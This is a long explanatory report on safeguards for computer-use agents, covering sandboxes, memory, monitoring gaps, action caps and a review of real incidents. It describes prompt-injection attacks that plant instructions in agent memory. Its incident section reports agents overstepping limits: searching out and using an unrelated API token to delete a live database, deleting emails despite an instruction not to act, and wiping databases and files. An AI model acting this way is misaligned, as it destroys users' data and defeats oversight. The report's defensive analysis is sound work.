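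A network rule also doesn't cover traffic that takes another route. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* warns that the organization's egress settings in Cowork don't apply to web searches, pages Claude fetches through Anthropic's servers, or Claude's control of the Chrome browser.

### When the clicks land outside the sandbox

Some products, such as Cowork, keep the agent's code in a sandbox but let the agent operate the user's real desktop. Claude runs commands in the isolated environment, but it clicks on the user's own screen through the Claude app on that computer.

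Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* states that there is "no sandbox between Claude and your applications". Claude Code can run commands in a sandbox, but it also controls the screen on what Anthropic calls "your actual desktop".

Screen control removes much of the protection that the sandbox seems to offer. A Cowork user may connect only one folder, but through screen control Claude can open, change or delete files anywhere an approved application can reach. Cowork normally asks before permanently deleting a file, but that safeguard doesn't cover screen control. Pluto Security, a firm that took apart an earlier version of Cowork, found that Claude also browsed the web outside the virtual machine's network controls, using the person's real Chrome browser with its cookies and open logins.

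Anthropic has other safeguards for screen control. Claude must ask before it uses each application, and some sensitive ones, such as trading platforms, are off limits by default. Anthropic also strongly advises against using screen control to manage financial accounts. Still, a customer who reads that Cowork runs in an "isolated, temporary environment" could easily assume that the isolation extends to screen control.

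The agent's screenshots are a quick way to check which machine it is operating. If they show an employee's desktop, that machine is neither isolated nor disposable, wherever the rest of the software runs. With Windows 365 for Agents, they show the cloud PC because, according to Microsoft, the program that performs the clicks runs inside each virtual machine.

### What a wipe can't undo

Wiping the machine doesn't undo anything the agent did in the accounting program. The invoices are on that program's server, so a wrong amount remains after the wipe, as does a supplier record the agent shouldn't have created or an email it sent. Someone has to correct the entries in the accounting program, where the agent's separate account at least makes them easy to find.

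But a wipe can destroy things the company wanted to keep. If the session fails after 23 of the night's 40 invoices, the replacement machine starts from the original image, with no trace of the first 23. Microsoft tells developers to save progress regularly to storage outside the machine, and to have the agent get a new machine and resume from the last saved point.

If the harness saves its list only after every ten invoices, the new run will start at number 21 and enter three invoices twice. Saving after each invoice reduces the risk to one duplicate, but the machine can still fail after the accounting program has stored an invoice and before the harness has noted it. The accounting program itself is the safest record, so the agent should search it for the invoice number under that supplier before each entry. If the program has a setting that rejects duplicate numbers, the company should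 turn it on.

### Memory that outlives the machine

Passing a list of finished invoices from one run to the next is fairly harmless, but many agents pass on much more. Anthropic mentions stored memories about the user, files of standing instructions, connected folders and the saved state of scheduled agents. The agent loads these at the start of each run, so an instruction planted in any of them survives even a complete wipe of the virtual machine.

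*MemoryDojo* (2026), a test of such attacks, uses an example close to the invoice agent. An email falsely states that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory may act on this and leak one invoice, but an agent that stores the statement as a preference may go on leaking invoices in later sessions. *MemoryDojo* found that the attacks' success varied substantially between memory systems, so it matters how an agent stores and retrieves its notes.

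*MemHarmBench* (2026) describes a malicious instruction that stays in an agent's memory after someone has deleted the note it came from. A clerk who deletes a malicious PDF might therefore reasonably but wrongly think the problem is solved, when the agent has already stored the instruction.

Getting an instruction into memory may be the hard part for an attacker. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil and Sunku (2026) tested two programming agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with four models. They found it difficult to use outside text to make an agent overwrite its own memory files, but instructions already in those files could successfully attack both the current session and later ones. This is mildly reassuring for memory files that only the agent edits, but less so for a shared folder, where an attacker may be able to place a file without going through the agent. Agents that use a screen may also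 store their notes differently from these coding agents.

Memory can also be on even if nobody chose it for the job. Cowork's cloud sessions share the memory that Claude uses in ordinary chats, even though Anthropic destroys each session's sandbox. Users can view, edit and delete the contents of this memory.

The invoice agent hardly needs to remember anything between runs. If it needs to know that a supplier prints the invoice number at the bottom of page two, a clerk can add that to its instructions. A company that wants the agent to learn could let it write suggestions to a separate file, and a person would then copy the useful ones into a read-only file for the next run. The progress list should hold only invoice numbers and their status, because a comments field could carry an attacker's text into the next run.

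### What security staff can no longer see

Isolating the agent in a virtual machine also prevents the company's own security software from monitoring it. Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) programs, which watch a computer for signs of an attack. When corporate customers asked why their EDR programs couldn't inspect Cowork's virtual machine, Anthropic explained that the isolation was the cause. From the outside, the virtual machine looks like a single process with unreadable contents.

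Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring. Moving sessions to the cloud didn't solve the problem, since they no longer run on the customer's computers. Business customers can now stream Cowork's events to their monitoring systems, but these events are what Anthropic's software recorded, whereas an EDR program would observe activity independently.

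The company can avoid this loss by also managing the inside of the machine. The PCs in Windows 365 for Agents can be enrolled in Intune, Microsoft's system for managing company devices, and Microsoft provides session logs and live monitoring for them. The customer's Intune policies don't cover the browser that Microsoft hosts for Copilot Studio, and Microsoft doesn't recommend that browser for production use.

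Disposal also removes evidence along with the malware. If the service resets the PC at 1 a.m. and a clerk notices a strange draft at 9 a.m., the downloads and browser history are gone. The harness should therefore copy screenshots, actions and network requests during the run to outside storage where the agent can add records but can't change them.

Those copies also need protection, since they may show every supplier's bank details. In the version of Cowork that Pluto Security examined, some full records of the agent's tool calls stayed on the user's computer after the user deleted the session, in files that any program there could read.

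Even good logs may not reveal a leak. Anthropic notes that when a poisoned document leads an agent to send data out through a permitted service, the log records only a successful, authorized request. A reviewer would have to know that the job didn't require an upload to recognize the request as theft.

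## How does a hard cap on actions work, and where should it be set?

A step ceiling stops an agent after a fixed number of actions. Without one, an agent stuck clicking "Save" might never stop, and the company can wipe its machine only after the run ends. The ceiling takes only a few lines of code, but how well it protects the company depends on what the harness counts and how much harm one action can do.

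### A loop that has to end

A capped loop for the invoice agent could look like this:

```
used = load_count(job)              # from outside the agent's machine
repeat:
    reply = ask_model(history)
    if reply requests no actions:
        stop("no more actions requested")
    for action in reply:
        n = size(action)            # pressing a key 20 times counts as 20
        if used + n > CAP:
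            stop("cap reached")
        used = used + n
        save_count(job, used)
        result = perform(action)
        add result to history
```

The model can't change `used`, so a malicious PDF can't change it either. The harness checks the cap before every action, so a long batch can't run past it. It also saves the new total before performing the action. If it crashes between the two, it has counted one action too many, which is safer than one too few. The harness and the saved count must be outside the machine the agent operates, because an agent with a command line could otherwise edit the count or start a second copy of the loop.

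*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) proves that a capped loop always ends, because every pass adds to the count, nothing lowers it, and the loop stops when the count reaches the cap. The proof assumes that each pass ends by itself, which isn't guaranteed for an agent that uses a screen. A frozen program may never respond to a click. Even normal actions can be slow. Anthropic's toolset lets Claude wait, or hold down a key, for up to 300 seconds, so 700 such waits would last about 58 hours.

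A run therefore also needs a time limit, and the harness must be able to interrupt an action already under way. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' own software, a loop with a 120-second limit ran for over 300 seconds because the program checked the time only between attempts. An unrelated default setting eventually stopped it.

When they fixed this, they found that most of the time limits were far too low. Of their 69 loops, 65 allowed 60 seconds for ten attempts, or six seconds each, while real agents took a median of 48 seconds per turn. Nobody had noticed because nothing enforced the limits on an attempt in progress. A company can check its own cap by setting it to five for a test run and confirming that the agent stops after five actions.

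### What to count

A harness can cap several things, and each cap misses something.

| Cap on | What it limits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | Replies from the model | How many actions each reply contains |
| Actions | Clicks, keystrokes and other operations | How much a single action changes |
| Elapsed time | The length of the run | How much a fast agent can do in that time |
| Money | The bill for the model | Harm that takes few model calls |
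| Effects | Records created or changed | Any kind of change that nobody thought to count |

The harness can enforce caps on turns, actions, time and money by itself. It usually can't tell what a click does, so either the accounting program or a separate script that reads the program's records has to count the effects.

A turn once meant roughly one action, but many models now request several actions in one reply. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of long office and creative tasks from XLANG Lab and collaborators, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 103 turns and 482 tool calls per task when it could batch its actions, or nearly five calls per turn. GPT-5.5 made about 150 calls in 95 turns. With the same cap on turns, the Claude agent could therefore make about three times as many calls as the GPT agent.

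*Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026), a test of long web tasks, found that GPT-5.4 requested about two actions per reply on average but up to 24 in a single reply, while Claude Opus 4.6 always requested exactly one. If a company chose a turn cap using Opus 4.6 and later switched to a model that batches actions, the same cap would allow several times as many actions.

A developer can prevent batching with a setting in Anthropic's interface that limits Claude to one action per reply. A cap on turns then works almost like a cap on actions, except that a single key-press action can repeat the keypress up to 100 times. The restriction doesn't seem to hurt performance much. In *OSWorld 2.0*, Opus 4.8 completed 18.5% of tasks with single actions and 20.6% with batches, which took fewer than half as many tool calls at about the same price. That is one comparison on 108 tasks, so the small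 difference in success may be chance.

A single action can also have many effects. Jang and colleagues describe how GPT-5.4 gathered details of ten surgeons, built a table in one Python command and pasted it into a spreadsheet in one go. If the accounting program accepts pasted rows or an imported file, one action could create hundreds of invoices. A command that runs a script is worse, because the script can contain a loop whose iterations the harness doesn't count.

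The cap also has to cover every type of action the agent can take. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* limits its agent to 100 actions on the graphical interface per task, but doesn't count looking at the screen, reading files or running commands. This rule follows a public leaderboard's convention and is reasonable for comparing agents, but as a safety limit it would leave the command line uncapped.

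### The limits that products offer

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* documents the Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on the same software as Claude Code. Developers can cap an agent's turns and spending, but neither cap is set by default. The spending cap also covers spending by any helper agents that the main agent starts.

Anthropic's sample code for computer use stops after ten replies by default, as the 2025 version did. The current sample returns the conversation in the same form whether the model finished or ran out of replies, so a harness that doesn't check which happened could report a half-done job as complete. A developer who copies the sample should change this.

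Cua provides sandboxes and software for computer-use agents, and its *Agent Loops* describes a spending cap, with an example that stops a run that costs more than $5. Microsoft's Windows 365 for Agents has no maximum running time because Microsoft designed sessions to last from seconds to days. It has a 30-minute idle timeout, but any request restarts it, even one that only reads the screen size.

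| Setting | What it limits | Default or example | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| `max_turns` (Claude Agent SDK) | Replies that request tools | No limit | Error result; the session can resume |
| `max_budget_usd` (Claude Agent SDK) | Spending | No limit | Error result; the session can resume |
| `max_iterations` (sample code) | Replies | 10 | Returns the conversation |
| `max_trajectory_budget` | Spending | $5 | Raises an error |
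| Idle timeout (Windows 365 for Agents) | Time without a request | 30 minutes | Closes the session and resets the PC |

None of these settings counts individual clicks, so a company that wants to cap actions has to write the cap into the harness or turn off batching.

A money cap is a poor substitute for a cap on actions because the price of an action varies widely. In *OSWorld 2.0*, Opus 4.8 cost about 15 cents per tool call when it batched them, and MiniMax M3 cost less than one cent. At those rates, $5 would pay for about 33 calls with Opus 4.8 and about 680 with MiniMax M3. If prices fall, the same money cap allows more actions. A money cap is still worth having to control the bill.

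### How much damage a cap allows

If a run can take at most N actions, and the most harmful action available to it does damage d, then

total damage ≤ N × d

If an agent can take at most N actions, and each can lose the company at most d, the total loss is at most N × d. The cap sets N, and the account's rights mostly determine d. If the agent is logged in as the finance manager, d could be the company's whole bank balance, so a small N doesn't help. If the agent can only create drafts, d is the cost of one bad draft, and the company can probably afford N of them.

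A cap can't stop a destructive action that takes only a few steps. Deleting every supplier might take three clicks, and a harness with a cap of 700 would allow all three. A cap of 50 would still allow them, but it would limit the agent to about four invoices a night. *OSWorld 2.0* describes an agent that uploaded a project to GitLab with a secret key still in one of its files. One upload was enough to expose the key, and any cap that let the agent do its job would have allowed it.

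The bound holds only if d includes everything that follows from an action. Many accounting programs offer recurring invoices, so one click on "Repeat monthly" might create a draft every month for years. The agent's account shouldn't have permission to set up recurring invoices. The bound also covers only one run. If an agent makes bad entries for five nights before anyone notices, the damage could be five times as large.

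### A cap for the invoice agent

Suppose the company has recorded a few hundred successful runs of its invoice job. (These figures are invented.) A successful run of 40 invoices takes about 480 actions, or 12 per invoice, and 99% of successful runs finish within 620 actions. The company sets the cap at 700, which leaves a little room for unusually long runs.

The number of wrong drafts a misbehaving agent could create with 700 actions depends on the fewest actions needed to create one. The agent normally takes 12 because it also opens the PDF and checks its work. If a tester using keyboard shortcuts can create a draft in six, 700 actions are enough for 116 wrong drafts (700 / 6 ≈ 116.7).

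If the accounting program can also limit the agent's account to 60 drafts a day, the maximum falls to 60, which still leaves room for a normal night of 40 invoices. This limit is better because it counts the records the company cares about and doesn't depend on the harness working properly. But the company should check when the program starts a new day. If the job starts at 11 p.m. and the count resets at midnight, the agent could create 60 drafts before midnight and more afterwards, and the action cap would again set the maximum at 116. A limit over any 24-hour period avoids this.

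The figure of six actions needs careful testing, because a mistake there changes the answer a lot:

- If a second click on "Save" stores a second copy of the invoice, each extra copy takes only one action. An agent that fills in one form and keeps clicking could create 695 drafts.
- If the program has a "Duplicate invoice" button that takes two clicks, the cap allows about 350.
- If the harness counts turns instead of actions, and the agent batches as heavily as Opus 4.8 did in *OSWorld 2.0*, 700 turns would allow about 3,270 actions, or 545 drafts.

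The daily limit keeps the total at 60 in all these cases. Many accounting programs don't have such a limit. With those, the company could run a script that counts the agent's new drafts every few minutes and disables the account once there are 60, though the agent might create a few more between runs.

A cap of 1,000 instead of 700 would stop fewer slow runs that are working correctly, but the agent could create 166 wrong drafts instead of 116. With one run a night, only three or four clean runs a year should take more than 620 actions, and fewer still would reach 700. If a clean run is cut off, a clerk has to enter the last few invoices in the morning. This is so little work that a fairly tight cap makes sense for this job.

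The company needs many runs to estimate the 99% figure. In a trial of 30 clean runs, there is a 74% chance that none is among the longest 1%. The longest run in a short trial is therefore probably too low to use as the cap, so the company should start with a looser cap and tighten it later.

The cap should also depend on the amount of work. At the end of the month the agent might receive 80 invoices, which would take about 960 actions. The harness could allow 17.5 actions per PDF, making the cap 700 for 40 invoices and 1,400 for 80. It would also need a fixed maximum, because otherwise anyone could raise the cap by sending the company hundreds of PDFs.

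### Stopping sooner when nothing is happening

With a cap of 700, an agent that gets stuck on the first invoice can still take nearly 700 useless actions. A cap of perhaps 40 actions per invoice would stop it much sooner. The harness could then end the run, or move on to the next invoice if the program is in a known state.

Bhardwaj and colleagues use a more general rule, which ends a loop after a set number of attempts without progress. They tested it with a cap of ten attempts and a limit of three without progress. The loop ended after three attempts when a simulated worker made no progress, and after seven when the worker made progress on only the first four. The worker was a simple script, so the test shows that the counting works but not how often real agents get stuck.

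Their system uses evidence from an independent checker, not the worker's own report, to determine whether there has been progress. For the invoice job, the harness could look up how many of the night's invoice numbers now have a draft. It should count distinct numbers, because if it counted all drafts, an agent that saved the same invoice repeatedly would appear to be making progress.

The same check can end a run that has succeeded. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had people label each step that agents took on about 300 desktop tasks, and used the labels to build automatic judges. It found that Claude Opus 5 sometimes took actions unrelated to any part of the task, occasionally for more than 50 steps, in runs where it completed every part. In an accounting program, such actions add risk without any benefit. Once the harness finds that all 40 drafts exist and match their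 PDFs, it can end the run without waiting for the model to stop.

The check has to be thorough, though. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested their own checkers with files that kept their structure but lost their content, such as documents with headings and nothing beneath them. The checkers accepted 14 of 60. A check that only counts invoice numbers would accept 40 drafts with the wrong amounts.

### How much success depends on the cap

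Benchmarks also cap the number of steps, and researchers have tested higher caps on a few of them. The effect ranges from none to very large.

*Odysseys* reports the largest gain from raising the cap. Its 200 tasks on live websites include comparing products across shops and planning trips, and another model judged whether the agent had met every requirement. When Jang and colleagues raised the cap from 100 steps to 200, counting each model reply as a step, Claude Opus 4.6's success rate rose from about 44% to 76.5%. The rate was still rising at 200 steps, and 14.5% of runs used all 200.

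With the lower cap, 39% of the Opus runs ran out of steps. The agent often kept gathering information and never wrote the document the user had asked for, as happened in six of the 12 runs that scored zero. An agent that finishes one invoice before opening the next avoids most of this problem, because each saved draft is useful even if the run ends early.

Extra steps didn't help a weaker model. On 76 of the hardest tasks, Qwen 3.5-9B had solved one after 100 steps and still only one after 200. Opus went from about 10% to 65% on the same tasks. Qwen often switched between browser tabs without making progress, so a higher cap would only have given it more time to do that.

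In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 completed about 14% of tasks whether the cap was 150, 300 or 500 steps. It averaged only 95 steps even with the 500-step cap, so the cap probably didn't end most of its runs. The agents lost track of requirements, guessed when they should have asked, and didn't check their work, and a higher cap doesn't fix these problems.

Raising the cap has a small effect on shorter tasks. *OS-Symphony* (2026) reports that the success rate of Agent S3, running on GPT-5, rose from 54.1% with 50 steps to 56.6% with 100 on the older OSWorld benchmark. Tasks there take about 30 steps on average, so 50 was already enough for most of them.

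How much a cap lowers the success rate therefore depends on how often capable agents need more steps than it allows. A company can't work this out for invoice entry from benchmark results, because invoice entry is repetitive and most benchmark tasks are varied and open-ended. The company's own record of successful runs is a much better guide. It should review that record after changing the model, since a new model may need more or fewer steps.

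Before each reply, the harness in *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* shows the model how many actions remain. This might help an agent finish the most important work before the cap stops it, but it might also lead the agent to skip checks as the number gets low. The harness still has to enforce the cap.

### Stopping without leaving a half-finished record

A hard cap can end a run partway through a task. If the agent has filled in the supplier and date but not the amount, a program that saves forms automatically will leave an incomplete draft in the ledger. If the program doesn't save automatically, the entry is lost when the machine resets, which is usually better.

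The harness can avoid most interruptions partway through an invoice by giving the agent one PDF at a time and checking the action count between invoices. With a cap of 700, it could start another invoice only if at least 40 actions remain. If no invoice takes more than 40 actions, the hard cap never interrupts one.

Those 40 actions should come out of the 700, so that an operator who reads "700" in the settings can rely on it as the maximum. Bhardwaj and colleagues make the same choice with their time limits, reserving part of the declared time for the worker to write a handover note rather than adding time at the end. They also make two exceptions that seem sensible. When a person presses the emergency stop, the run ends immediately with no handover, and a failed handover can't change the run's recorded outcome.

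For the invoice agent, ordinary code should write the handover, because an agent that hit the cap may be confused or under an attacker's influence and can't be relied on to report what happened. After the run, the harness can read the drafts from the accounting program and list which invoices have a complete draft, which have an incomplete one and which have none. A clerk can then finish the work or delete the bad entries.

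The harness must also report that the run hit its cap. The Claude Agent SDK, for example, returns a specific error type and no final text, so a program is unlikely to treat a capped run as finished.

### Restarts that reset the counter

Companies often set scheduled jobs to restart when they fail. If the scheduler treats a capped run as a failure and restarts it up to three times, and the count resets to zero each time, the agent can take 2,800 actions over four runs of 700. That is enough for 466 wrong drafts.

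Bhardwaj and colleagues give a general formula for this. They consider jobs made of several steps, in which each step has a limited number of attempts. An attempt in their sense is a whole piece of work followed by a check, so it might contain hundreds of clicks. When a later step fails, the system can send the job back to an earlier one. They call this a repair, and it gives the reopened steps a fresh set of attempts. If mᵥ is the number of attempts allowed for step v, and R is the number of repairs allowed for the whole job, then

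total attempts ≤ (R + 1) × (sum of all mᵥ)

Suppose the invoice job has three steps: extracting data from the PDFs (up to three attempts), entering drafts (two) and comparing the drafts with the PDFs (two). Without repairs there can be at most seven attempts. With two repairs there can be at most 21, because seven is multiplied by R + 1 to count the original round as well as the repairs. The true maximum is often lower, since a repair may reopen only some of the steps, but an operator can calculate the limit of 21 from the settings before the job starts.

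The simple argument for a single loop doesn't work here, because a repair raises the number of attempts left. The proof therefore tracks both the attempts left and the repairs left. Each attempt lowers the first number. Each repair raises it again but uses up one of the R repairs, which are never restored, so the job must eventually run out of both.

This explains why Bhardwaj and colleagues insist on one repair budget for the whole job. If each step had its own budget, and reopening a step refilled it, two steps could keep reopening each other forever while each limit appeared to work. Separate budgets that never refilled would also run out eventually, so the essential requirement is that reopening a step must not refill its repair budget. A single budget is the easiest way to ensure this, and it keeps the formula simple.

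The proof holds only if every attempt ends and no step waits for a person's approval, since there is no limit on how long a person might take. It also guarantees only that the job stops. In one of the researchers' own tests, an agent program returned nothing, and the loop used every attempt and halted as the proof predicts, with no work done.

The count must survive a crash. Bhardwaj and colleagues read the number of repairs from a permanent log, because a count held in memory returns to zero when the program restarts. When they removed this protection to see whether their tests would catch the change, the test ran without end. Wiping a disposable machine would also erase any count stored on it. The pseudocode for the invoice agent therefore loads the count for the job, not for the run, from storage outside the machine.

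Anthropic's Agent SDK makes it easy to defeat a cap by accident. When a run reaches its limit, the SDK's example code suggests that the developer resume the session with a higher one. That is fine if a programmer is watching, but a script that did it automatically would remove the cap. The SDK also restarts the turn count for a message that was still waiting when the limit was reached, so a harness that queues messages such as "please continue" could give the agent a new allowance each time.

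The harness should treat a crash and a capped run differently. If the cloud PC fails after 300 actions, the harness can get a new one and continue automatically with the remaining 400. If the run reaches the cap of 700, it should stay stopped until a person has looked at the screenshots and found out why. Only about one clean run in a hundred takes 620 actions or more, so a run that reaches 700 has quite possibly gone wrong, and restarting it may repeat the mistake.

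## Which safeguards would have stopped the incidents that have happened?

Between December 2025 and September 2026, AI agents deleted a working environment in Amazon's cloud, emails in a Meta director's inbox, a company's customer database, the contents of a website and 48,000 files. Narrower access would have prevented most of this damage. Keeping certain files off the agent's machine might have prevented two of the incidents, but wiping the machine afterwards would not have restored anything. A step ceiling might have shortened one incident.

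| Incident | What the agent did | Account with fewer rights | Disposable machine | Step ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Kiro, December 2025 | Deleted a cloud environment to rebuild it; 13-hour interruption | Prevented it | No difference | Probably no difference; could have made it worse |
| Summer Yue's inbox, February 2026 | Deleted emails when asked only for suggestions | Prevented it | No difference | Might have shortened it |
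| PocketOS, April 2026 | Deleted a live database in nine seconds | Prevented it, if the limits covered every credential in reach | Prevented it, if the credential stayed off the machine | No difference |
| Personal website, July 2026 | Emptied a live database with 22 tables | Prevented it | No difference, unless the agent had only a copy of the database | No difference |
| Claude Code, September 2026 | Deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds | Might have limited it | Saved the originals, if the agent had worked on copies | Probably no difference |

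### PocketOS and the token nobody gave the agent

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes what happened on the afternoon of Friday 24 April 2026:

1. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in "staging", a test version of the service that PocketOS kept apart from the live one.
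2. The agent hit a mismatch in some login details and chose to fix it by deleting a volume, which is a storage disk at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS.
3. It had no credential for this, so it searched for one and found an API token in a file unrelated to its job. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web addresses.
4. It sent Railway one request with that token, and Railway deleted the volume that held the live database. This took nine seconds.

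The volume's own backups disappeared with it, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. The next morning, the rental companies had no record of customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway then recovered the data. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) quotes Crane confirming this on 27 April. Railway's Abdelwahab also writes that PocketOS got everything back, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Many people will have read only Crane's first post, which he wrote while the loss still looked permanent.

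Later retellings also disagree about the credential. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) calls it a key to Amazon's cloud, but Crane and Railway, the two parties who would know, both describe a Railway token.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Crane could have chosen a token with fewer permissions. Crane wrote that every Railway token could do everything. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project, but concedes that Railway's setup process didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest route gave Crane the token with the broadest access.

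The narrower project tokens Abdelwahab describes might not have saved the database. Crane presumably managed web addresses for the live service, so he would have needed a token that worked there. Project tokens limit where the holder can act, but Abdelwahab mentions no limit on which operations they allow. A token that could only change web addresses, which is the kind Crane asks for, would have prevented the deletion.

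Giving the agent a restricted account of its own would not have been enough either, because the agent used a credential that nobody had given it. The equivalent for the invoice agent would be finding the finance manager's password in a forgotten text file and using it.

The agent would have found no token if PocketOS had run it on a fresh virtual machine holding only the files for the staging job. Copying the whole project folder for convenience might have brought the token along. A step ceiling would not have helped, because the deletion took a single request.

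Railway already had a protection that would have reduced the damage, but it didn't cover deletions through the API, which the agent used. Customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but API deletions took effect immediately. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee explains this difference to a customer who lost a volume on 13 April and says the API deletion is permanent. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API.

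An agent clicking through Railway's website would therefore have done less harm than this one did with a single command. Software companies build confirmations and undo periods into their screens because people make mistakes, and these also give some protection against a computer-use agent's mistakes. The undo period is more useful than the confirmation. Crane suggests making users type a volume's name before deleting it, but an agent can read the name on the screen and type it. His other suggestion, approval by text message or email, is better as long as the agent can't open the mailbox.

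### Kiro and the engineer's permissions

In mid-December 2025, customers in part of mainland China lost access for 13 hours to AWS Cost Explorer, which shows them what they spend on Amazon's cloud. Four people told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes without intervening, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions, and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which is normally required.

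Amazon disputes the story. In its public reply, it blames "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same interruption. It adds that the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer contacted it about the problem. Amazon had also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

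Employees also described a second outage, involving an older tool called Amazon Q Developer. Amazon told the newspaper that user error caused both incidents and that the second had not affected a customer-facing service. It later called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". These statements are compatible if something went wrong inside Amazon without reaching customers.

Whether the December outage is blamed on the user or the AI, the tool had more access than its job required, so the question of blame hardly affects the choice of safeguards. If Kiro had used an account that could inspect the live environment but not delete it, the deletion would have failed. Such an account is harder to design for an agent that repairs faults than for one that enters invoices, because repairs differ from day to day and some require deleting things.

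Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The equivalent for an unattended run would be to have the agent prepare its changes overnight and an engineer apply them in the morning.

A disposable machine would have made no difference, because the environment Kiro deleted was in Amazon's cloud, not on the computer running it. A step ceiling could have made things worse, because an agent that deletes an environment to rebuild it would leave nothing running if it reached its limit before finishing the rebuild. Anyone who sets a ceiling for this kind of work should first make sure that the agent can build the replacement before it removes the original.

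### An inbox and a lost instruction

Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, used an agent called OpenClaw to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her telling it "don't action until I tell you to." The agent started deleting emails anyway. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it to shut down its processes.

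According to Yue, her inbox was so large that the agent had to compact its history, and the summary omitted her instruction. Chen measured the same failure in tool-calling tests. Yue had also deleted every "be proactive" she could find in the agent's instruction files beforehand, though she wasn't sure she had found them all.

The same setup had worked for weeks on a small practice inbox, which presumably never grew large enough to trigger compaction. A company that tests its invoice agent on five PDFs and then gives it 40 could run into a similar failure, so at least one trial run should be as long as a real one.

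Accounts of the damage differ. Windows Central reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, but the *Summer Yue* entry in the AI Incident Database records an attempt to delete them. In her own post, Yue describes watching the agent "speedrun deleting" her inbox, which supports Windows Central's account, but she gives no number. Windows Central doesn't mention whether she recovered any of the emails.

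Read-only access would have prevented all of this and still let the agent make suggestions, which was all Yue wanted. This is the clearest case of the five. Many mail services let a program connect with permission to read but not delete. Read-only access is harder to arrange for an agent that uses webmail through the screen, because whoever is logged in can normally delete. The owner would have to share the inbox with a second account that can only read it, which some mail systems allow.

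Wiping the Mac mini would not have restored any email deleted from the mail server. Running the agent on a cloud machine might have shortened the incident, because Yue could perhaps have shut the machine down from her phone.

A step ceiling would have stopped the agent without anyone having to intervene. It could have saved most of the emails if the agent deleted them one at a time, but few or none if it deleted hundreds in one command. The ceiling also couldn't have been very low, because reading through a large inbox takes many actions. A separate limit on deletions, set to zero for this job, would have worked better.

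Yue was watching her agent, so the run was not strictly unattended. A person watching has time to stop an agent that works through a list if a stop button is within reach, but the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to stop it.

### A command with a harmless name

In July 2026 a developer reworking pages on a personal website connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the site's live, Supabase-hosted database. The agent had permission to read the code, run commands and repair the database's structure and contents. About ten minutes later the data was gone. The Russian news article *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026) reconstructs the incident from the developer's Reddit post.

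The agent was using Prisma, a tool for managing the structure of databases, and ran a comparison command called `prisma migrate diff`. To make the comparison, the command empties and rebuilds a scratch area called a "shadow" database. The agent entered the live database's address as the address of the shadow database, so Prisma emptied the live database and began rebuilding it from an outdated set of instructions.

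All 22 tables lost their contents, including user accounts, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared altogether because the outdated instructions didn't mention them. The developer could restore most of the data from backups and other sources but had to rebuild parts of the site.

If the agent's account had lacked the right to empty or remove tables, the database would have rejected the command, whatever it was called. But the developer wanted the agent to repair the database's structure, which may require those rights. Antipov recommends a separate test database, which resolves the conflict. The agent gets full rights over the copy but can only read the original, and a person applies the finished changes.

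Blocking commands by name would have been less reliable. A filter for words such as "drop" or "delete" would have missed this command. Antipov suggests requiring approval for every command that begins with `prisma migrate`. That rule would have sent this one to a reviewer, but a reviewer who saw the word "diff" might well have approved it.

Madden (2026), writing for Prisma's maker, argues instead in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that such disasters are failures of tools more than of agents. The article belongs to a series promoting a new version of Prisma, so Madden has a reason to find fault with the old one. He has a point, though, because a person could also run a "diff" without expecting it to erase a database. But developers can't redesign Prisma, whereas they can decide which database the agent may change.

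Running the agent in a virtual machine would not have helped if the agent still had the address and password of the live database. The developer had connected the agent to that database on purpose, and would probably have done the same if the agent had been running in a sandbox.

### Files on the user's own computer

Disposable machines work better when the agent damages local files. Fadilpašić's *'I broke something'* (2026) reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes another case, in which a Claude agent deleted the syllabus and a year of lecture notes.

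If an agent works on copies inside a virtual machine, the originals survive even if it deletes every copy. They are at risk again when the harness copies the results back. Some synchronization programs make the original folder match the copy exactly, so they would delete any original whose copy is gone. The harness should put finished work in a new folder and leave the old one alone until somebody has checked the results. This takes almost no effort for a job such as renumbering the pages of a syllabus.

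A step ceiling would probably not have saved the 48,000 files. The agent deleted over 400 of them a second, much faster than a model can request separate actions, so one or a few commands must have deleted most of them. An account with fewer rights could have limited the loss to the folders the agent needed, but if the job was to tidy those folders, the agent would have needed the right to delete from them.

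### The television series that no agent deleted

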